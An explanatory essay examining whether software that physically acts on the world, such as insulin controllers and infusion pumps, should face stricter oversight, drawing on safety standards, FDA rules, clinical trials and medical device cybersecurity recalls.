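# Physical actuation as a threshold for stricter oversight of AI systems

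## What it means for software to act on the physical world

Software performs physical actuation when its output changes the physical world through a machine and no person carries out the step. Suppose a program measures the flow of a chemical through a pipe and calculates that the flow is too high. If the program displays "reduce the flow" and an operator turns the valve, the output is advisory, because a person must read it and act on it before anything physical happens. If the program turns the valve itself, that is physical actuation, even though the calculation can be identical in both cases.

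Some AI systems only process information, while others also act on the physical world. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much this difference should affect assurance, meaning the evidence and independent checking a system needs before people trust it in use, and the monitoring it needs afterwards. Some would put all systems that physically move something in a stricter class. Others would count physical action as one risk factor among several, or doubt that it is the right criterion. The question already arises in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes in power, water and manufacturing. In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which warns of process models that drift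 over time and of bypasses around safety processes.

### The parts of a system that acts

NIST, the US standards institute, defines an actuator as the mechanism by which a control system acts on its environment, usually by converting electric current or fluid pressure into motion. Pump motors, valves and robot joints are examples. Under NIST's definition, the control system can be a fixed mechanism, software or a human being. The valve is therefore an actuator in both plants, which differ only in who or what commands it.

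Software that commands an actuator often works in a closed loop. It reads a sensor, sends a command, and reads the sensor again to set the next command. The security researcher Bruce Schneier pointed out in *Security and the Internet of Things* (2017) that a household thermostat exists to control the furnace and only incidentally records the temperature. A fault in a closed loop directly affects the next command. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at a low reading, the furnace keeps running. If the sensor only fed a display, the display would show wrong temperatures, and someone in the room would probably notice that the room was warm before acting on them.

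Engineers seldom leave a loop like this unguarded. They may add an independent limit, a simple mechanism separate from the main controller that blocks commands outside a safe range. On the pipe, this could be a metal stop that keeps the valve from opening too far. They may also add a safety function, which brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For example, a switch could shut the line when pressure passes a set value. Industry grades these functions into safety integrity levels according to how rarely they may fail. Engineers also choose a fallback state, which the system enters when it detects a fault or loses its inputs. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, gives examples from several industries: limits on torque, speed and force that protect people working near robot arms, force thresholds on surgical instruments, and energy systems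 that return to manual control when an AI-driven action goes outside the tested range.

A person can also be the guard. With a human in the loop, someone must approve an action before it takes effect.

### Degrees of actuation

Several arrangements lie between software that shows a number and software that runs a plant unattended. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale for them, which has ten levels, in 1978. They devised it for the remote operation of undersea vehicles, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The table sets six degrees of actuation beside the nearest of those levels, following the wording in a presentation at GSAW (2020), a workshop on spacecraft ground systems.

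| Degree | The program at the pipe | Nearest level, Sheridan and Verplank |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the flow reading | 1: the human performs the entire task |
| Recommend | Shows "reduce the flow" | 2 to 4: the computer offers options, suggests one, or selects one for the human to perform |
| Act after approval | Turns the valve once the operator agrees | 5: the computer acts if the human approves |
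| Act unless vetoed | Turns the valve in 30 seconds unless the operator objects | 6: the computer acts unless the human stops it in time |
| Act within fixed limits | Turns the valve as it calculates, up to a mechanical stop | None |
| Act freely | Turns the valve as it calculates | 7 to 10: the computer acts, and the levels differ mainly in what the human learns afterwards |

The lack of an entry for mechanical stops is a real gap in the scale. Sheridan and Verplank measured how a human and a computer share a task, and a mechanical stop is neither a human nor a computer. An unsupervised controller working behind a good stop may well be safer than one that waits for a tired operator's approval, so a high level on the scale does not by itself mean that a system is dangerous. The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to one-dimensional scales on related grounds. He treats the level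 of automation and the level of human control as separate dimensions, and thinks designers should aim for a high level of both.

The degrees also make it less obvious where "physical actuation" begins. The definition above draws the line between recommending an action and acting after approval, because the machine does the rest once the operator agrees. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead calls an environment "mediated" if a human must interpret, decide or act before the software's output has any physical effect, and "physical" only if no such human step is needed. By that definition, a valve that waits for approval counts as advisory.

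How much this matters depends on whether the operator considers each request before approving it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) lists preventing "meaningless approvals" among the open problems for agents that ask their user for permission. A post on the website of the IET, a British engineering institution, warns that if every action needs approval, approvals become routine, and that routine approvals are themselves a risk. When an operator agrees by reflex, "act after approval" differs from "act freely" only by a short delay. Limiting a system to advice has a similar weakness, because people sometimes follow wrong advice.

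### Three answers

One answer treats actuation as a yes-or-no threshold that moves a system into a different set of requirements. Schneier, who made an early case for this, described two traditions in security. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and buildings try to get things right the first time, with testing, certification, professional licences and government approval. Makers of ordinary software release quickly and repair what breaks. He thought the second tradition was good enough while software was largely harmless, but saw a fundamental difference between a crash that loses a spreadsheet and one that stops a pacemaker. He proposed a new US regulatory agency for a world in which the internet acts directly on physical things, though he wanted the two traditions to work together and did not ask for the first to replace the second.

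Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, come closer to proposing a threshold in the strict sense. They want national bodies to require that embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, pass safety evaluations and obtain certification before public use. They accept that its risks overlap considerably with the general risks of language models, but argue that safe models would not be enough to make robots safe. Some problems appear only once a model has a body, such as differences between the simulation in which a robot learned and the room in which it works, or a mismatch between new software and old hardware. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) supports this argument. It says that a weakness that produces a false sentence in a chatbot may produce a physical hazard in a robot, and that managing the hazard takes more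 than testing the model. Perlo and colleagues would still vary the requirements within this class, and would not test a child's toy in the same way as a driverless limousine.

The second answer is graded assurance, in which requirements rise with the assessed risk instead of being triggered by a single feature. *MIL-STD-882E*, a 2012 system safety standard from the US Department of Defense, takes this approach. Engineers first place each software function in one of five control categories, ranging from autonomous control of hardware with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene down to software with no bearing on safety. They then combine the category with the severity of the possible accident, from catastrophic (for example, a death or a loss of $10 million or more) to negligible. Each combination yields an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work required. Index 1 requires analysis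 of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 3 drops the analysis of design and code, index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires none of this work.

Autonomous control gets index 1 if an accident could be catastrophic and index 4 if it would be negligible, with lower numbers meaning more scrutiny. Software that only informs an operator's decisions gets index 3 where the stakes are catastrophic, so an advisory program can face more scrutiny than a program that moves hardware by itself. Actuation still matters, because at catastrophic stakes, moving from advice to autonomous control adds the analysis of design and code.

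Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give actuation a similar role in a scheme for AI agents. They score an agent's "efficacy" from 0 to 5, according to how much it can change its environment and whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. For any agent that can do more than observe, moving from a mediated to a physical environment adds exactly one point. So an agent with limited powers over physical things scores the same as one with moderate powers that works through people. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) grades oversight in critical infrastructure, assigning one of four modes according to the task's complexity, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise recommends requirements in proportion to a system's authority and potential physical effects.

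On the third answer, physical action is a poor proxy for what matters: how severe the harm could be, how fast it would arrive, and whether anyone could reverse it. Much of the case comes from *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. He considers using "physical interaction" to define which systems a law covers, and observes that industrial robots and vending machines would both qualify, although their risks have little in common. He quotes Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who argue that the law needs rules against unsafe driving but doesn't need rules to decide whether a car is a robot. The IET post distinguishes advice from action of any kind, physical or not, so sending, buying and deleting fall under the stricter rules along with changes to machinery.

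Schuett would still use physical interaction, but in combination with other elements, such as the application and the technique behind it. This puts him somewhere between the second answer and the third, which differ only slightly. In a graded scheme, actuation keeps some weight of its own. If it is only a proxy, an assessor who already knows the severity, speed and reversibility of the possible harm learns nothing more from knowing that the system can act physically.

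### The argument for a threshold

The case for a threshold begins with irreversibility. Nobody can undo a crushed hand or a lethal dose the way an operator can correct a wrong number on a screen. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define physical environments partly by changes that persist and that no one can simply reset. The objection is that some physical effects are reversible and some irreversible actions are not physical. A room that a thermostat has overheated cools down again, while the IET post counts payments, deletions and messages to customers among the actions that are hard to reverse, and none of these needs an actuator. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also name reversibility, along with speed and scale, as a dimension that their scheme might still need to add, which suggests that "physical" does not already capture it.

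Human correction, the main safeguard for advisory software, may come too late when software controls equipment directly. A closed loop can issue many commands before a person has understood the first, and a vehicle at speed needs a certain distance to stop however quickly someone spots the mistake. This argument is strong for fast loops, but many physical processes are slow. A large tank may take hours to overfill, and Perlo and colleagues concede that batteries, limited processing power and a restricted range of motion constrain robots in ways that do not apply to purely digital agents. Software without an actuator can also be very fast. The IET post gives the hypothetical example of one wrong decision applied to 5,000 customer tickets. Having a person carry out the physical action does not guarantee enough time for correction either. The Department of Defense puts a display in the same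 category as semi-autonomous control of hardware if it requires an operator to carry out a set action immediately to prevent an accident.

These two steps give a reason to worry about physical effects, but the reason to prefer a yes-or-no line to a careful estimate of risk comes from the last step, that the line is easy to observe. Schuett rates physical interaction well for precision and practicability, since a system either can manipulate its surroundings or cannot. Estimates of risk are much harder to check. The Department of Defense concedes in its standard that the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine and that historical data cannot supply it, so its engineers look at the software's degree of control instead. Ease of observation seems to be the best argument for thresholds, because the graded schemes also end up relying on features that an inspector can see.

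But a clear threshold can still be in the wrong place, as the vending machine example shows, and this one is less clear than it first appears. If one program sends a request to a second program, which runs the pump, it is unclear whether the first also counts as acting on the physical world. A manufacturer has a reason to add an approval button that people will press without thinking, to avoid costly oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its environment and the tools people connect to it. An inspector would therefore have to examine each installation, and examine it again whenever someone connected a new device.

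### Three tests

Whether these objections rule out physical actuation as a threshold depends on how such a threshold works in particular industries. Schuett's requirements for legal definitions suggest three tests. The threshold should include the cases that need stricter oversight, leave out those that do not, and produce a rule that achieves its purpose.

A physical actuation threshold fails if software that only gives advice or moves data causes serious physical harm but is exempt from the stricter rules.

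A rule that requires certification for harmless devices, such as vending machines and thermostats, wastes effort that inspectors could spend on industrial robots and may keep useful products off the market.

Stricter oversight may not reduce harm. A regulator could apply it to the right systems but require paperwork that prevents no accidents. Oversight can also cause harm. Schneier reported that some medical systems could not receive security patches because a patch would have invalidated their government approval.

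## Insulin software that recommends a dose and software that delivers it

Insulin dosing is a useful first case because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for software that recommends insulin adjustments and software that makes a pump deliver insulin. Both kinds can use the same glucose readings, so the main difference between them is physical actuation.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much causes hypoglycemia (low glucose), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and occasionally death. Too little causes high glucose and a build-up of acids called ketones, which can progress to diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. Many patients wear an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, which has a sensor under the skin. The pump supplies a slow background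 flow (basal insulin) and larger doses (boluses) at meals or to correct a high reading. Doctors generally want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL).

### Two rules for the same readings

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest, whatever its actual risk, and needs premarket approval. The FDA can move it to class II if "special controls", requirements that the agency writes for that type of device, would make it reasonably safe and effective. Later manufacturers can then use a less demanding process, the 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

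The advice rule, 21 CFR 862.1358, dates from June 2018, when the FDA authorized a program called DreaMed Advisor Pro. According to the FDA's review, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, the program analyzes a patient's records of glucose, insulin and meals and recommends new pump settings, which a physician can approve, reject or change. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) bars manufacturers from intending such a device for automated insulin dosing.

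The delivery rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, followed in December 2019 with Control-IQ, a Tandem Diabetes Care program that runs on an insulin pump. According to Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology*, which reproduces the FDA's decision memorandum, the program predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, adjusts or suspends basal insulin every five minutes, and can give correction boluses by itself. Users must still start meal boluses. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) defines the device type by two functions, calculating drug doses and commanding a connected pump to deliver them.

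Both types of software are class II, but software that delivers insulin is subject to different special controls from software that only recommends a dose. The FDA has in effect put a yes-or-no threshold for actuation inside a graded system.

| Subject | Software that recommends (862.1358) | Software that commands a pump (862.1356) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | Robust data showing that the recommendations are clinically valid | Data on performance in the intended patients and in realistic use, for every intended use |
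| Human factors | Data showing that users understand the recommendations | A study showing that users can operate the device safely, plus a training plan |
| Lost communication | No specific control | Tests showing that therapy stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns |
| Event log | No specific control | A stored record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections |
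| Sensors and pumps | The manufacturer sets accuracy requirements and describes compatible devices | Only sensors and pumps from two FDA categories, unless the agency accepts an alternative |
| Duties after sale | General duties that apply to all devices | General duties, a plan dividing complaints and investigations among the manufacturers, and further data collection if the FDA asks for it |
| Automated dosing | Not allowed as an intended use | The purpose of the device |

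The controls on lost communication, event logs and permitted categories of sensor and pump appear only when software delivers insulin. The same is true of the requirements for secure pairing between devices, safe operation when incoming data fall outside the specified bounds, and a warning against use in children unless evidence supports it. Most of these make sense only for a controller. A controller that loses contact with its pump may have no record of whether the last dose went in, and investigators need a log because nobody watched each command. The plan for dividing duties reflects the modular design. As MedTech Dive explained when the FDA authorized Control-IQ, a complete automated system combines a sensor, a pump and a controller, each from its own regulatory category. Three different companies may have made these parts, so a fault that a patient reports to one company may lie in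 another's product.

A few of the requirements for controllers would suit advisory software just as well. The FDA requires makers of controllers to trace every hazard to a control tested in the final design. The advice rule does not require this, although the agency lists hypoglycemia from a wrong recommendation among the risks of the advisory device. In practice the gap is narrower, because FDA reviewers examined hazard analyses for both Advisor Pro and Control-IQ. The advice rule has requirements of its own. Manufacturers must describe how their software generates recommendations and must have a strategy for reducing dosing errors and limiting the harm from those that remain. Both rules require secure data transmission, and section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act adds cybersecurity duties for connected devices of either type.

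### How much evidence each side needed

The first product of each kind reached the market on very different amounts of clinical evidence. For Advisor Pro, nine physicians in Germany, Israel and Slovenia reviewed data from 15 young patients. The program's advice was generally similar to theirs on basal rates and on insulin for carbohydrates. It differed on the correction factor, the setting for how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and the physicians also disagreed among themselves. A second study, at a children's hospital in Israel, compared six patients treated on the program's advice with seven treated on a physician's. The FDA accepted these results as support for safety but found the studies too small and short for definitive conclusions about glucose control. For Control-IQ, Tandem ran a six-month randomized trial with 168 people, and the FDA then ordered a follow-up study of at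 least 1,354 people.

The physician's review partly justifies the difference, since Advisor Pro may not send recommendations to a patient until a professional has approved them. But the advice rule now also covers calculators that patients use themselves. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* lists one product code for professionals' calculators and another for dose calculators that use readings from a glucose monitor. The second group includes the SmartBolus Calculator, which the FDA cleared under the advice rule in August 2022, according to Innolitics. The calculator is part of Omnipod 5, an insulin pump system whose automatic algorithm falls under the delivery rule, so one product contains both device types. When a user accepts the calculator's suggestion, the pump delivers the same insulin as it does under the automatic algorithm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call this action mediated because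 the user approves it first, and the FDA likewise treats the calculator as advisory.

The Control-IQ trial gives some idea of how often users change a recommended dose before approving it. Control-IQ has its own bolus calculator, which fills in the sensor's glucose reading automatically. Users accepted the recommended dose unchanged for about 90% of some 18,900 boluses. Low glucose was about equally common after accepted and adjusted doses, except when glucose started above 250 mg/dL. In those cases, five or more readings below 70 mg/dL followed 13% of the accepted doses and 9% of the adjusted ones. The comparison was not randomized, and accepting a good suggestion is not a mistake. Still, users changed so few doses that it is doubtful whether a patient's approval alone justifies much lighter rules.

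### Software that can only stop the pump

Some controllers can suspend insulin but cannot increase it. The FDA's *Product Classification* database lists them under their own product code, QJS, but they are class II devices under the same delivery rule as Control-IQ. One example is Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, whose latest clearance, from February 2026, is listed on Innolitics. It stops insulin when the sensor reading falls to a chosen limit, or when the software predicts it will do so within 30 minutes. The suspension lasts 30 minutes to two hours, unless the user resumes delivery sooner.

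A falsely low glucose reading could make the suspend-only controller withhold insulin that the patient needs. But high glucose usually takes hours to become dangerous, each suspension has a time limit, and the controller cannot raise the dose above what the user has programmed. A bolus calculator, by contrast, can recommend an overdose. A ranking by worst plausible error might well put the suspend-only controller below the calculator, yet the controller is subject to a longer list of controls.

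The FDA used to distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of software. In June 2018, nine days after authorizing Advisor Pro as a class II device, it approved Tandem's pump with Basal-IQ, a feature that can only suspend insulin delivery, through the full premarket approval route. Innolitics describes a randomized crossover trial of 102 people behind that approval, compared with 13 patients in Advisor Pro's treatment study. The present rule is more flexible because many of its controls require whatever evidence the FDA considers appropriate, so reviewers can ask less of a device that can only withhold insulin. Assurance is therefore graded case by case among devices that have crossed the actuation threshold.

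### The FDA's guidance on closed loops

The special controls set out what a manufacturer must show but leave open much of how to design a safe controller. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), addresses some of these design questions. It covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust treatment in response, including insulin systems, ventilators and anesthesia machines. A closed-loop device's class still depends on its risk.

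Much of the advice concerns the fallback state. If a sensor disconnects, for example, a device might alert the user and switch to a preset rate of delivery. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how quickly the user can respond and to display what the user needs to take over, such as how much drug the patient has received and why the mode changed. Insulin delivery cannot safely stay off for long, because a patient without insulin can develop ketoacidosis within hours, so the natural fallback is the basal rate that the patient and doctor have already programmed.

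A sensor reading that is accurate enough to inform a person may not be accurate enough to control a pump, which is why the delivery rule restricts which sensors a controller may use. The FDA wants manufacturers to account for sensor delays, drift, interference from other treatments and missing data, and in some devices to detect a failing sensor and switch to a backup or a fallback. The guidance also recommends a maximum dose, a maximum rate of change, and a ceiling on the total delivered over time that includes any drug the body has not yet responded to.

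Manufacturers should test the finished device under the worst conditions they can reasonably foresee, including sensor dropouts, pump failures and patients who respond unusually. No clinical trial can cover every combination of these conditions, so the FDA accepts tests on simulated patients, either entirely virtual or connected to the real hardware. It wants separate evidence that the simulation is realistic. It also generally expects the patient model used for testing to differ from the one used for design, because testing with the same model could miss its errors.

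Automation changes the user's role from acting to watching. The FDA warns that users may lose track of the patient's condition, lose their skills, or trust the device too much, a tendency known as automation bias. A hazard specific to closed loops is that a controller can keep blood pressure steady by raising the dose, so the pressure alarm never sounds and the user may not notice that the patient is getting worse. Where safety depends on the user stepping in, the FDA wants test results showing that users can do so. It also suggests that trainees practice with failures, so that they experience misplaced trust before it can harm a patient.

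### A dose calculated from a wrong reading

A simplified example shows what a sensor fault can do. Suppose a patient's true glucose is 100 mg/dL but the sensor reads 180. The target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50. The software divides the gap between reading and target by the effect of one unit:

(180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units

Those 1.4 units lower glucose by 70, from a true value of 100 to about 30, which is dangerously low. The correct dose was zero, because the patient was already below the target.

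If an independent limit caps each dose at 0.6 units, the patient's glucose falls by 30 and ends at about 70, the bottom of the usual range. The limit works without detecting the sensor error, but if the reading of 180 had been correct, the capped dose would have left the patient at 150 instead of 110.

In a closed loop, a cap on single doses is not enough. Insulin acts slowly, so the sensor may still read 180 five minutes later. Software that subtracts the 0.6 units already given then calculates that the patient needs 0.8 more, and the cap allows 0.6 of that. Five minutes later, the software gives the remaining 0.2. The patient has now received all 1.4 units within ten minutes, and their glucose is again heading for 30. To protect this patient, the cap has to apply to the total delivered over a longer period, which is why the FDA's suggested ceiling on cumulative delivery matters.

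A person who reads "1.4 units" on a screen and takes that dose suffers the same harm. The outcome may be worse with a syringe than with a capped pump, because a syringe does not limit the dose. The person does have a chance to notice something odd, perhaps by remembering that they have not eaten or by doing a finger-stick test. They cannot do this while asleep, and a controller that adjusts insulin every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Automatic delivery therefore adds speed and removes one possible check, but the glucose reading and the dose calculation determine the size of the overdose.

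Some drugs can cause sensor errors of this kind. Innolitics' *Control-IQ Technology* record for a 2020 clearance includes Tandem's warning that patients who take hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, should not use Control-IQ. The drug can falsely raise the readings of a compatible sensor, and the resulting excess insulin could cause severe hypoglycemia. Advisor Pro carries a similar caution about drugs that affect sensor readings, such as acetaminophen.

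### What the Control-IQ trials found

The 2019 trial took place at seven US sites with people aged 14 to 71. Investigators randomly assigned 112 of them to Control-IQ and 56 to a pump and sensor without automated delivery. After six months, the Control-IQ group had glucose levels between 70 and 180 mg/dL 71% of the time, up from 61% at the start, a gain of 2.4 hours a day. The other group stayed at 59%. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.6% to 1.6% with Control-IQ and from 2.8% to 2.3% without it. Every participant finished the trial, and *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review of the field, cites this as a sign that people found the technology acceptable.

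The safety results were less clear. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycemia. One person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed. There were 13 reportable episodes of high glucose or ketosis with Control-IQ and two without it, a higher rate even after accounting for the Control-IQ group being twice as large. The FDA thought differences in reporting might explain this. Home ketone meters provide some evidence for that explanation, because they recorded 14 high readings in the Control-IQ group and 15 in the smaller group.

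Investigators also paused the trial for each of two software faults, which Tandem then patched. One caused wrongly timed suspensions and correction boluses, and several times gave patients too much insulin, though nobody was harmed. The other stopped insulin inappropriately for about 45 people, one of whom developed ketosis. These faults are probably the best evidence for the stricter clinical requirements, because a study the size of Advisor Pro's might easily have missed both, and patients would then have encountered them at home without investigators watching.

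The trial was too small to compare rates of rare events, and its participants were relatively well educated. The FDA's order for a larger study addressed both problems. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology*, which reports that follow-up, found lower rates of severe hypoglycemia and ketoacidosis over 12 months than in historical data. On average, adults' glucose was in the target range more than 70% of the time and children's more than 60%. The results are reassuring, but the study had no control group, and people who adopt a new pump may differ from the patients in older records.

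### Results, clearances and a recall since 2025

Later trials have confirmed the benefit. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, a meta-analysis from August 2025, pooled seven randomized trials and found that Control-IQ raised time in range by 11.75 percentage points, with similar effects day and night. Control-IQ did not significantly reduce daytime hypoglycemia, so most of the gain came from less time at high glucose.

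A May 2025 clearance of Control-IQ+, the successor to Control-IQ, drew on a study in which 173 people used it for 13 weeks with the insulin Lyumjev. According to Innolitics, 1.7% of them (three people) had severe hypoglycemia, compared with 6.1% in a US patient registry, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. None had ketoacidosis, compared with 2.8% in the registry. With so few participants, the study provides little evidence about rare harms.

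Once the FDA knows a type of controller well, it may not ask for a new clinical trial. In December 2025 it cleared an Omnipod 5 algorithm that lowered the minimum glucose target users can choose from 110 to 100 mg/dL. A lower target leaves less room before hypoglycemia. The manufacturer, Insulet, supported the change with a simulated trial. According to Innolitics, the trial compared simulated results at 100 with real-world results at 110. Medtronic's clearance two months later relied on virtual patients and on clinical data that the FDA had already reviewed.

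The FDA also agreed in advance to certain future changes by Medtronic, under a predetermined change control plan. Medtronic can connect its software to additional devices without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. This partly answers Schneier's complaint that a medical system could lose its approval over a security patch, although Medtronic's plan covers new connections, not patches.

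Faults have still reached the market under the delivery rule. In February 2025, Tandem began a recall that the FDA put in class 1, its most serious category. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), a new version of the pump software miscalculated glucose trends after a break in the sensor's connection if the estimated reading was above 255 mg/dL. Control-IQ+ could then deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA attributed the defect to a change in the software's design.

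Tandem's defect arose from lost communication, a hazard that the special controls list and that manufacturers must test for, but this requirement did not ensure that the tests covered this combination of a gap and a high reading. Other safeguards worked better. The recall covered only 63 units, and Tandem telephoned customers the day after starting it to tell them to turn off Control-IQ+. With the software off, their pumps could still deliver insulin at the programmed rates.

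### What waiting costs patients

Patients who wait for an automated system keep managing their own doses, which is also dangerous. *Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* cites long-term follow-up of an earlier diabetes trial in which half the participants reported severe hypoglycemia, at 35 to 40 episodes per 100 patient-years. Without Control-IQ, a typical trial participant would spend 2.4 fewer hours a day in the target range, or nearly 900 fewer hours over a year.

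The FDA authorized Control-IQ for people aged 14 and over in December 2019, and authorized the same software for ages six and up in June 2020. In the 101-participant trial behind the extension, children using Control-IQ had their glucose in range 67% of the time, against 55% for the others, and neither group had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. In hindsight, many children spent about three fewer hours a day in range during the six months between the two decisions than they would have with the software. But the FDA had only limited interim data on children at the time, and the concern about age was reasonable. Control-IQ is only for patients who weigh at least 55 pounds and take at least ten units of insulin a day, and Tandem warned that it might be unsafe for children under six.

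FDA review does not seem to cause most of the delay for delivery software. The agency authorized Control-IQ in about five months and Advisor Pro in about ten, though two products are too few to show a pattern. Later versions can get through review faster. The FDA cleared a Control-IQ+ submission of February 2026 in 73 days, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. The clinical trial is probably the larger burden, and developers would have needed some trial anyway to persuade doctors to prescribe the system.

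Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) recounts that, before Control-IQ, the FDA had approved automated dosing software only as part of a single predefined system, in class III. The move to class II lets patients combine compatible sensors, pumps and controllers, and lets manufacturers build on earlier decisions. The FDA kept the trial, the logs and the follow-up study but dropped the stricter approval process. That looks like a good trade on the evidence so far, since the trial exposed real faults and the follow-up found no rise in severe harm.

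### Machine learning and language models

Neither insulin rule depends on how the software calculates a dose, so both can apply to software that uses machine learning. The FDA's closed-loop guidance gives little detail about machine learning. Manufacturers should describe the model and its training, show that the data represent the intended patients, and discuss their test plans with the agency.

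More detailed guidance came in June 2026 with ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization. It explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risk management, to devices that use machine learning. According to ISO (2026), it does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI. Its scope therefore depends on the technique a device uses rather than on actuation. It covers a machine learning program whether the program only recommends doses or runs a pump, and it excludes language models in both roles.

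A company that wanted a language model to control an insulin pump could still use ISO 14971 itself, and in the United States it could apply under the delivery rule. It would have to meet every special control and persuade the FDA that its product was substantially equivalent to existing controllers. If it failed to show equivalence, the product would start in class III, as any new type of device does. The same would apply to a language model that only gave advice.

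## Connected infusion pumps and the FDA's cybersecurity rules

The FDA's special controls for insulin controllers apply when software commands a pump. Congress's cybersecurity requirements instead apply when a device contains software and can connect to the internet. Infusion pumps are a good case for comparing the two triggers because they act directly on the patient and the FDA has more than two decades of recall records showing how they fail.

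An infusion pump pushes fluid into a patient's body at a set rate. Insulin pumps are one kind, and hospitals use larger ones to give blood, opioids, blood thinners, chemotherapy and drugs that maintain blood pressure, usually through a vein. *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls* (Chen, 2026) says that an error of a few milliliters per hour can be fatal with some of these drugs.

A nurse normally enters the drug and the rate, and the pump's software then runs the motor, often for hours. Most hospital pumps also have software limits on dose and rate, called guardrails. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* explains that staff once had to enter these limits by hand, but many pumps now come with preset limits for each drug. Guardrails can catch a misplaced decimal point, but they are part of the pump's software, so an intruder who controls that software may be able to change them too.

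### How an outsider could change a dose

Hospitals connect pumps to their networks so that staff can update drug limits and collect records without visiting every bed. Many insulin pumps use short-range radio to exchange data with glucose meters and other equipment. If a pump accepts commands without checking who sent them, anyone who can reach the connection and knows the message format can send one. The pump then speeds up, slows down or stops as if a nurse had pressed the buttons. It may not sound an alarm, because nothing in it is broken.

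Even perfect guardrails would not stop every such attack. They block excessive doses, but a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug may be in danger within minutes if an attacker stops the pump.

### Symbiq and MiniMed

On 21 July 2015, the US Department of Homeland Security's industrial control systems team reported that outsiders could get into Hospira's Symbiq, a hospital infusion pump. Ten days later the FDA published *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* (2015), which covered version 3.13 and all earlier versions. Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed that someone could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose, according to AHA (2015), the American Hospital Association's news service. The FDA strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible.

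This was less of a sacrifice for Hospira because the company had already announced in May 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq for business reasons, as MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses* points out. Some third-party sellers still had the pump, and Engadget's *FDA tells hospitals to ditch IV pumps that can be hacked remotely* (2015) reported that the FDA warned hospitals not to buy it from them.

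The second case involved insulin pumps that patients wear. In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (27 June 2019), the FDA announced that Medtronic was recalling the MiniMed 508 and several models in its Paradigm series. A stranger nearby could connect to one of these pumps by radio and make it deliver too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not fix the pumps with an update, so it offered replacements. About 4,000 patients in the United States were using the recalled pumps, according to AHA (2019).

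While they waited, patients were advised to keep the pump within their control, watch their glucose closely, cancel any bolus they had not intended, and keep the pump's serial number private. The FDA later recommended that manufacturers not use serial numbers as cryptographic keys, because patients may give them out when asking for help or checking whether a recall affects them.

The FDA knew of no adverse events or unauthorized access involving Symbiq pumps in health care settings, and of no reports of patient harm from the MiniMed weakness. This is good evidence that attacks were uncommon, but it does not rule out a few. Dangerously low glucose in a diabetic patient has many more likely causes than an attack, and a pump that keeps poor records would leave investigators little evidence of one.

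The two weaknesses also differed in scale. An attacker had to be near a MiniMed user and could probably harm only one person at a time, while someone inside a hospital's network might have been able to reach many Symbiq pumps at once.

### What section 524B requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The text, which appears as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to "cyber devices". A cyber device meets three conditions:

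1. It includes software that the company seeking authorization has validated, installed or authorized.
2. It has the ability to connect to the internet.
3. It has technological features, again validated, installed or authorized by that company, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

None of the conditions for being a cyber device concerns what the device does to the patient. A thermometer that sends readings by Bluetooth can qualify, but an elastomeric pump, in which a stretched balloon squeezes the drug out, does not because it has no software. Yet elastomeric pumps act physically on patients and can be dangerous. Chen counts 109 recalls of them, 14 in the FDA's most serious class.

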